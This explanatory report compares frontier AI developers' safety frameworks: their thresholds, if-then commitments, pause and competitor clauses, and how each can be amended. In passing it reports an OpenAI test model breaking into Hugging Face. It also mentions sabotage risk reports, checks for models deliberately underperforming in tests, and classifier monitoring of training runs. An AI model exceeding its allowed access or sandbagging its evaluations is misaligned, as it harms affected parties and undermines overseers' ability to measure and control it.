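# Safety frameworks of frontier AI developers: what they commit to and how they disclose dual-use risk

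## What developers publish about safety, and who publishes it

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier AI developer sets out which severe dangers it watches for, how it tests its models for them, and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, followed within eight months. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

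Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list several more names and treat all of these documents as one kind of corporate policy, which outlines how the company manages risk and justifies why those practices keep the risk acceptable. The justification is harder to write and easier to leave out, because it requires an argument, while the outline only has to describe what staff do.

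Companies also publish test reports, periodic risk assessments, rules for customers and essays on particular dangers, but only some of these contain promises.

### The basic terms

Much of the information a frontier model can provide is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. Knowledge of how a virus spreads, for example, helps both vaccine makers and attackers. A developer cannot simply delete the dangerous material, because biologists need much of it for legitimate work.

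AI companies differ in which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks they cover. In METR's overview, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon include all four, OpenAI and Meta include chemical and biological risks, and G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, includes only biological risks.

Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with the model than without it. Suppose a home cook's bread rises four times out of ten with a cookbook, and seven times out of ten when the cook also has an experienced baker on the phone. The baker's uplift is three loaves in ten. That uplift would look far larger if the baseline were a cook with no cookbook, so a claim about uplift means little unless the company names its baseline.

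A capability threshold is a level of model ability, described in advance, at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Google also sets lower thresholds, which it calls alert thresholds, to leave time to prepare those safeguards. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure when a model reaches a stated threshold.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, a post of September 1, 2026, that its Astra model was the first to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says a model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The designation requires stronger safeguards.

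Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model. A developer trains its model to refuse some requests, screens questions and answers with classifiers (smaller models that sort text into safe and unsafe), monitors accounts, and reserves some capabilities for vetted users (trusted access). It also protects the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the classifiers, monitoring or account checks.

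The clearest account of how the layers fit together is an October 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) keeps on the web page for its policy and labelled non-binding. Access controls would come first, with safeguards adjusted to the type of customer. Classifiers would then score both the user's request and the model's answer, updating the score as the model wrote. In a slower form of monitoring, a cheap model would then scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. The plan ended with a procedure for spotting and patching new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions.

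### The kinds of document

The developer writes all of the documents below, though outsiders sometimes contribute tests or reviews. The documents differ in when they are published and what they are for.

A safety framework comes first. It sets rules for models that may not exist yet, and the company revises it when it sees fit. Revisions can be frequent. Anthropic's version history and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) together list nine numbered versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from February 2026 onwards, so quotations from the RSP need a version number.

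Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, staff first identify the domains where severe harm looks most likely. These are currently CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how close it comes to the thresholds. If it reaches one, they apply mitigations, estimate the remaining risk and decide whether it is acceptable.

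Google has two sets of thresholds. Without mitigations, a model at a Critical Capability Level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and Google must support its estimate of the remaining risk with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. In April 2026 Google added a lower set, called Tracked Capability Levels, to catch less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

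OpenAI has two frameworks. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices line up with legal requirements in California and the European Union, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The two cover different dangers, so a reader needs both to understand OpenAI's scope. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The newer document covers cyber offence, all of CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

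A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a company publishes with a model, covering its tests, results and safeguards. It gives the findings for one model under the rules set out in the company's framework, so the two need to be read together. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) serves as the system card for the model Google released in autumn 2026. About a dozen of its pages cover CBRN: the threat models, the assessment against the critical and tracked levels, tests by independent outsiders, and whether the model noticed it was being tested and deliberately did badly. Companies tend to publish a shorter announcement as well, such as Dragan and Popa's blog post of October 13, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Such a post is useful as an introduction but is a poor substitute for the report for readers who want to know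 what the tests found.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how large the risk from its models is, given the safeguards. Anthropic made these reports part of its policy when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and says they quantify risk across all its deployed models. The policy has rules on their timing, contents, redactions and external review. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say over the company's board, has been able to request an external review and must approve the reviewer.

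This extra document exists partly because thresholds can be hard to apply. Earlier in February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but it also wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work, alongside the yes-or-no finding. Thresholds are convenient while models are plainly below them, but when a model is close to one, readers learn more from the argument about risk than from the yes-or-no finding.

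A roadmap lists the safety work a company intends to do. Anthropic calls its version the Frontier Safety Roadmap and updates it as it finishes work. In April 2026 it marked two goals as complete, which were to launch a set of ambitious research projects and to complete an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither goal depended on what any model could do. A company can complete every goal on its roadmap without having said what it would do about a dangerous model.

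A biology statement is a publication on biological risk and defence, separate from the safety framework. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published one in 2026. Companies publish these statements when they have a position to argue or a programme to announce, and the timing is not tied to a release or test result. The statements may contain some of the most specific material on biology, but a commitment made in one becomes part of the framework only if the company adds it to the framework.

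The usage policy binds users rather than the company. It tells customers what they may not do with the model, including weapons work, and applies from the day they open an account. It is meant to give the company grounds to cut off their access. It is not evidence that the model would refuse a forbidden request or that anyone would notice one. Readers have to look for that evidence in the system card. Google's, for example, has a section on monitoring and account enforcement after launch.

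A transparency page is a web page where a company gathers its safety documents and sometimes adds figures on enforcement. The company can edit it at any time, so it has no fixed publication date. The better pages keep a log of changes. Anthropic's page for its scaling policy gives the effective date of each version and, for several versions, a redline showing what changed. If a page has no log, readers can detect unannounced edits only by comparing it with a saved, dated copy.

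### How the frameworks came about

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic put the first one into effect on September 19 of that year. The UK government asked frontier companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit it hosted on November 1 and 2. On October 27 it issued a companion guide to nine processes such policies might contain. The first, "responsible capability scaling", is the basic outline of a safety framework. Under it, developers assess a model's risks before building and releasing it, set thresholds in advance, commit to particular mitigations at each threshold, and are ready to pause if the mitigations are not in place.

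The guide also defined a good threshold as one based on observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. The government conceded that the science of testing was too young for this standard to work for every risk, and following the guide was voluntary. The standard is still useful for judging any threshold a company writes.

OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which it described as a "living document". Google DeepMind (2024) published Version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024, with thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Three companies had published frameworks by the time of the AI Seoul Summit that same month, where sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish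 their own. Four more signed later.

The twelve companies in METR's December 2025 count are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, xAI, G42, the Canadian firm Cohere, the South Korean firm Naver and the start-up Magic. METR compared their policies and found nine recurring elements.

| Element | Policies with it, of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
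| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on the deployed model | 12 | |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests meant to bring out full capability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | |
| Updating the policy | 12 | |

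Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. Every company says it will put safeguards on its product, hold someone accountable and revise the document. Fewer name conditions under which they would stop. The rarest element is the intention to test a model in a way that does not underestimate its capabilities. Its absence undermines the other elements, because a weak test can leave a dangerous model below every threshold.

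METR recorded whether an element was present, which shows little about how firmly a company had committed to it. It also described what companies had written without comparing it to an ideal. Stelling and colleagues instead started from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that a framework should state a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk the company will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. METR's nine common elements include no such statement.

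Eleven of the twelve policies name biological weapons or biological threats among the dangers they cover. The exception is Cohere's framework, which covers risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

### Who has a framework

Parts of METR's list quickly went out of date, as Anthropic and Google have both since issued new versions. Anthropic revised its policy so often in the first half of 2026 that there may well be a version later than July's. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework on August 18, 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and Astra neared the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's post on Astra still linked to the April 2025 version (OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*,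 2025).

METR's list shows that Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA had safety frameworks in December 2025, though any of them may have replaced theirs in the year after. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot were not on the list, but any of them could have published a framework in 2026. The companies' own sites are the place to check.

**Safety frameworks as known in December 2026**

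| Company | Document | Version and date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, effective July 8, 2026 | Anthropic's policy |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 15, 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | OpenAI's framework; Constantin |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 | OpenAI's announcement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Google's framework |
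| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | In place by December 2025 | METR |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | In place by December 2025 | METR |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | In place by December 2025 | METR |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | In place by December 2025 | METR |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | In place by December 2025 | METR |
| Mistral | Unconfirmed | Not on the December 2025 list | METR |
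| DeepSeek | Unconfirmed | Not on the December 2025 list | METR |
| Alibaba | Unconfirmed | Not on the December 2025 list | METR |
| Z.ai | Unconfirmed | Not on the December 2025 list | METR |
| Moonshot | Unconfirmed | Not on the December 2025 list | METR |

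## Working out what a framework commits a company to

A safety framework mixes promises with plans, descriptions and advice, sometimes in a single paragraph. Grammar is not a reliable way to tell them apart, since "we will" can introduce anything from a firm duty to a hope. Readers can work out most of what a framework commits a company to by sorting each sentence into one of five classes. The examples below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the April 2025 text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its companion document on legal requirements.

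| Class | What the company is telling the reader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional duty | It will do this whatever its models can do | Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months |
| If-then commitment | It will do this if a stated condition arises | OpenAI will have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches its High threshold |
| Stated goal | It intends to achieve this and may fail | Anthropic wants its own testers to outdo the outsiders it pays to find jailbreaks |
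| Description of present practice | It does this now | OpenAI encrypts its model weights |
| Recommendation to others | Developers in general should do this | Anthropic thinks developers of the most dangerous models should be able to resist well-funded attackers |

Only unconditional duties and if-then commitments bind the company. Some of the most ambitious passages in these documents are goals or recommendations, which are not binding.

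What a company commits to depends more on the verb after "will" than on "will" itself. Anthropic "will publish" risk reports, and anyone can check whether it has. It "will strive to avoid" weakening its roadmap goals just because it cannot reach them, and "will work toward" comprehensive outside review. In those two cases it commits only to making an effort, so it could try and fail without breaking the commitment.

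A sentence in the present tense can describe current practice or state a commitment. When OpenAI writes that model weights "are protected through encryption", it describes what it does now and leaves itself free to change the method. When it writes that a model whose remaining risk is too high "is not deployed" unless further measures reduce that risk enough, it sets a condition for deployment, so the sentence belongs with the if-then commitments.

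Tables need particular care because a single row can mix commitments, goals and recommendations. Anthropic's table of thresholds has columns for the capability, the company's own planned safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. One row concerns models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. In the middle column, Anthropic commits to keep its protections at least as strong as its existing AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) set, which includes classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security measures. In the same cell, it "expects" to meet the industry standard but cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting, so this is a goal. The third column is a recommendation, since it describes what "a frontier developer should" be able to argue. Anthropic would therefore break a commitment if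 it let its classifiers weaken, but not if it only fell short of the third column.

The row on automated AI research is easier to misread as a set of if-then commitments, because it places a list beginning "We will" beside a threshold. One item is an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for threats. According to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments from elsewhere. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 lists these logs among the goals on its roadmap, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

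A commitment elsewhere in the document can also make a description partly binding. When a risk report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep to the description or to track and report noteworthy changes. It can therefore drop a safeguard, but it must report the change if it is noteworthy.

### Six questions to ask of a commitment

Once a reader has identified a sentence as a commitment, they need to know what triggers it, what the company must do, by when, who decides, what excuses the company and who can amend the text. The answers affect how much OpenAI's promise about biological and chemical weapons commits the company to, even though the promise sounds simple.

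The commitment takes effect when OpenAI finds that a model has reached the High threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets the warning scores in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can ask for deeper work, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. The group weighs all the evidence together, so a high score alone does not establish that the model has reached the threshold. An outsider who saw the score could not be sure that the commitment had taken effect.

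If the group finds that the model has reached High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An appendix lists measures that might achieve this and ways to test them, but OpenAI warns that the list is not a definitive checklist. OpenAI is therefore committed to a result rather than to specific measures, and it judges for itself whether it has achieved that result.

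The deadline is clearer. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it deploys the model outside the company, and security controls in place while it is developing the model.

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, may accept the remaining risk, and can act without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse decisions.

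The main exception to OpenAI's commitments is a competitor clause, which lets a company do less than it promised, or go ahead, because of what rival developers have released. The group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to adopt them. Leadership can therefore rewrite the commitments it must keep, though the board can step in.

Anthropic concentrates authority in a similar way. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow. The officer also interprets the policy and receives reports that the company has broken it. Staff can instead report to an executive outside the officer's reporting line. If the complaint is about the officer, the possible recipients must include a board member.

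Google's staff likewise decide for themselves whether the risk remaining after mitigations is acceptable. At all three companies, the commitment depends on the company's judgement of its own model.

### The main duties side by side

For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the table shows only whether a provision exists, because it relies on METR's December 2025 comparison. The Anthropic column is based on the July 2026 text of its framework, and the OpenAI column on the April 2025 text.

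| Duty | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Keep protections against biological and chemical misuse at ASL-3 or stronger | Have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model at High | All three have conditions for halting a release |
| Internal use | Publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Safeguards during development at Critical; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use at High in cybersecurity | Not one of METR's nine elements |
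| Weight security | Maintain the security measures in ASL-3 | Meet a list of controls at High; no list yet for Critical | All three have provisions |
| Outside review | Required if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks | When OpenAI thinks it warranted and suitable outsiders are available | Not one of METR's nine elements |
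| Stopping development | Delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors | Halt at Critical until it has specified sufficient safeguards | Google and Meta have conditions; xAI has none |

Readers most easily overlook the duties that cover internal use, because a company may run a model on its own work for months before customers see it. Anthropic's 30-day duty covers misalignment and automated research but not biology. For models at the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards against biological misuse only before external deployment. Both gaps are understandable, since a company knows its staff better than its customers, but the safeguards described in a launch announcement may not have applied to internal use.

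OpenAI lists the security measures it requires for model weights at High, including layered defences, strict access limits, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing controls. For models that could help create novel biological weapons, it recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4, the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. SL4 appears in the recommendations column, so Anthropic has not promised to reach it.

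Anthropic's risk reports need a full external review only if they cover a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic can avoid the requirement by publishing more. That may be a good incentive, but it also means that a report on a highly capable model needs no external review if readers can judge its conclusions, unless the Trust asks for one. The rules for these reviews are fairly strict. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see an almost complete report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

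OpenAI's arrangement with outside evaluators goes far beyond what its April 2025 framework requires. It has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (November 2026). Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. OpenAI says the arrangement supports commitments it made in an accord with the White House. OpenAI could end the arrangement without breaching the framework.

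### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI's framework has the more direct stop condition of the two companies' texts. If a model reaches the Critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Because the standard only has to be "specified", OpenAI can satisfy that part of the rule by writing it down, and nothing in the text obliges it to publish the standard before work resumes. A separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but OpenAI's leadership again decides whether they do.

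When OpenAI wrote the rule, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. Before making that update, it judged Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity and set out the required safeguards in its post about the model. Updating the framework first was a stated goal, so OpenAI broke no commitment by missing it. However, the framework still contained no Critical standard when the first model met the stop condition.

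There was no sign by early December 2026 of the new Preparedness Framework that OpenAI had announced in August, so the April 2025 version is still the text to judge the company by. Several other publications could be mistaken for the replacement:

- On September 16 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. As reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, researchers send such cases to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further.
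- On September 28 came OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, with early guidelines on the safety documentation that "should be required" before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that it is still working on a framework to codify the practices.
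- OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, explains how the company contains models during research and monitors them after release. It is a description of practice.

Some of the firmest language is in announcements rather than in the frameworks. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model. Classifiers check every token, the small units in which a model processes text, and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes. They use roughly 20% extra computing. The requirement is an if-then commitment in form, because a set level of capability triggers a definite action. But until OpenAI adds it to the framework, the company can withdraw it without going through the amendment procedure.

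Other statements sound like promises to stop but bind nobody. OpenAI has written of fully autonomous self-improvement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The "we" could mean OpenAI, the industry or everyone. The halt rule for self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework is better evidence of what OpenAI has committed to.

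OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Under the proposal, described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a limit. Altman and Brockman leave open how anyone would enforce the limits. Because the proposal is a recommendation to others, it does not count as one of OpenAI's own commitments.

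### Anthropic's promise to pause, before and after version 3.0

In May 2025 Anthropic described its policy, then at version 2.2, as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk at acceptable levels. This if-then commitment required Anthropic to pause work on a sufficiently dangerous model until it had adequate safeguards.

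Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding standards are in the second group. Anthropic will advocate for them and use them to guide its planning, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's own plan for biology differs from what it recommends for the industry. For models that could help create novel weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, study the most worrying threats and send policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to them. For the industry, it recommends defences that even well-funded groups would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic could carry out its own plan in full and still release a model that fell short of its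 recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic must maintain the Frontier Safety Roadmap, publish a redacted version and report whether it has met the roadmap's goals. The goals themselves are "not hard commitments", so failing to meet one does not breach the policy as long as Anthropic reports the failure.

Most of Anthropic's binding duties now concern its risk reports. In each report, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify the risks. It must also discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the industry standard. If it falls short of its own recommendations, it must give readers an explanation, but it does not have to delay the model.

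An appendix on competitors still contains a narrow duty to delay. It applies when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends early if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival's progress can now end a pause even if Anthropic's safeguards have not improved.

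"Highly capable" also has a special meaning, which is that Anthropic has concluded the model crosses its threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in pace, or soon will, for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research. A model that could help design a new biological weapon, but met neither test, would not trigger the delay. Anthropic's promises to stop do not cover biological and chemical weapons, which are the main concern of the ASL-3 safeguards.

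Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and companies sometimes hold back when no rule requires it. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Such a decision is evidence of how a company behaves, but it does not help a reader predict what the company will do when it has more to lose from a delay.

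#### Why Anthropic changed the promise

Anthropic gives three reasons. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

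The second reason is political. Anthropic had hoped reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third is that one company alone might be unable to meet the requirements planned for more capable models. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to achieve, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

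These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that this situation had "not yet arisen".

#### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Critics charge that Anthropic broke a promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's own wording gives the critics some support, because it called the pledge a "public commitment" in 2025. Such a pledge is most valuable when it is hard to keep, so if the company can withdraw it as that situation approaches, the pledge was worth less than it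 appeared.

In its defence, Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, announced the change openly, and made it before reaching the levels at which it expected the old rules to become unworkable. It had also activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, as the earlier policy required. On this evidence, it is more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew the pledge than that it broke it, though the distinction is little comfort to an employee, customer or legislator who had relied on the pledge.

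The reasons also justify less than they seem to. RAND's assessment suggests that a single company may be unable to reach the highest level of security, but the company could still stop until it gets there. The case against stopping rests on a prediction that less careful rivals would carry on and the world would be worse off. That prediction may well be right, but Anthropic benefits commercially from believing it, so it needs more evidence than the policy provides.

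GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not follow. This seems right for someone judging a framework, because a modest promise that a company will keep is a better guide to its behaviour than a strict one it will abandon under pressure. However, admitting that safeguards are missing does not supply them, so a reader who credits Anthropic for its candour should still count the missing safeguards against its framework.

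### Competitor clauses

OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments both depend on their rivals, but in opposite directions. The table gives the conditions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

| Company and situation | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a rival is less careful | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area |
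| Anthropic: it is in the lead | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | It must delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic: its rivals are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | It must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
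| Anthropic: a rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival | It must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
| Anthropic: it argues that it adds little to existing risk | It judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead | It must publish further analysis; if the argument plays a major role, its board and the Trust must approve the risk report |

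Under its clause, OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. If the other developer had no safeguards, even very weak ones would be more protective, so much depends on OpenAI's judgment about the overall risk.

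The two documents set different defaults for when a company is uncertain about its competitors. If OpenAI cannot tell what a rival has done, it cannot use the clause, so its safeguards stay unchanged. If Anthropic cannot tell how close its rivals are, its duty to delay does not apply, because that duty requires clear evidence. Anthropic says it will often have too little information to know which scenario it is in and will have to use its best judgement. Such uncertainty is normal in this industry, so the difference in defaults probably matters more than the exact wording of any scenario.

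Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one of the rivals has poor safeguards. Neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic is not in the lead and its rivals are not all careful. Anthropic gave this kind of race as its reason for rewriting the policy. In this situation, the company has promised to report, to maintain its existing protections and to copy better safeguards where it reasonably can, but it has not promised to delay.

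OpenAI also takes rivals into account outside its competitor clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI does not commit to acknowledging this step publicly. A reader who checks only whether OpenAI has announced an adjustment could therefore miss a decision that would have been different without rivals' models.

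### Who can change the text

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the Trust has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record how it differs from the previous one.

OpenAI's leadership can change the Preparedness Framework after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can intervene. OpenAI promises to review the text at least once a year but sets no deadline for publishing changes. Its Frontier Governance Framework has a more formal process. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates, two boards or board committees see the material ones, and the company publishes those, with its justification, within 30 days of making them.

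Amendments made just before a commitment takes effect deserve the closest look. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. The company put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month. Anthropic argued that the threats behind the standard did not warrant that protection, because misuse by large numbers of people was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from a theft. The argument is reasonable, but a reader relying on the March version would have expected a stronger standard than the one that took effect.

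Not every change weakens the policy. In July 2026 Anthropic added a requirement to disclose when it has redacted a risk report. It also narrowed access to the complete reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, although the wider group still receives a version with minimal redactions.

The same update changed the threshold for automated research, on which Anthropic's promises to delay depend. In February, a model would have crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By July, Anthropic had specified that a dramatic boost from AI tools would not meet this test for faster progress if overall progress held steady or slowed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may just continue. The change makes it harder to cross the threshold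 in this one way, so a model that would have triggered a delay under the February wording might not trigger one now.

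## Comparing the thresholds for biological and chemical risk

An if-then commitment takes effect only when a model reaches the threshold, so a company that sets a high or loosely worded threshold has promised less than it seems to. Most companies started from the same idea when setting their biological and chemical thresholds, which makes the differences in wording easy to compare.

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) sets out the shared idea behind the thresholds. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the Forum's version, a model reaches the threshold if it gives people with little scientific training significant help in getting, making or using a biological weapon, beyond what other resources would give them. The Forum treats this as a reason to study the model further or add safeguards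 rather than as proof of danger, because an attacker would also need a laboratory and materials.

The table breaks seven companies' thresholds into five parts: who gets help, with what, how much, compared with what baseline, and how bad the harm must be. A dash marks a part that the threshold leaves out. Anthropic's two thresholds are abbreviated as CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rows use the framework versions in force in December 2026. The Amazon, Microsoft and Meta rows use quotations the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025. The xAI row relies on a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, which used xAI's August 2025 framework. These last four companies may have changed their wording since.

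| Threshold | Who gets help | With what | How much | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, known weapons | "significantly help" | – | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | "a well-resourced team" | Novel weapons, from design to deployment | "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
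| OpenAI High | "novice" actors | Creating known threats | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
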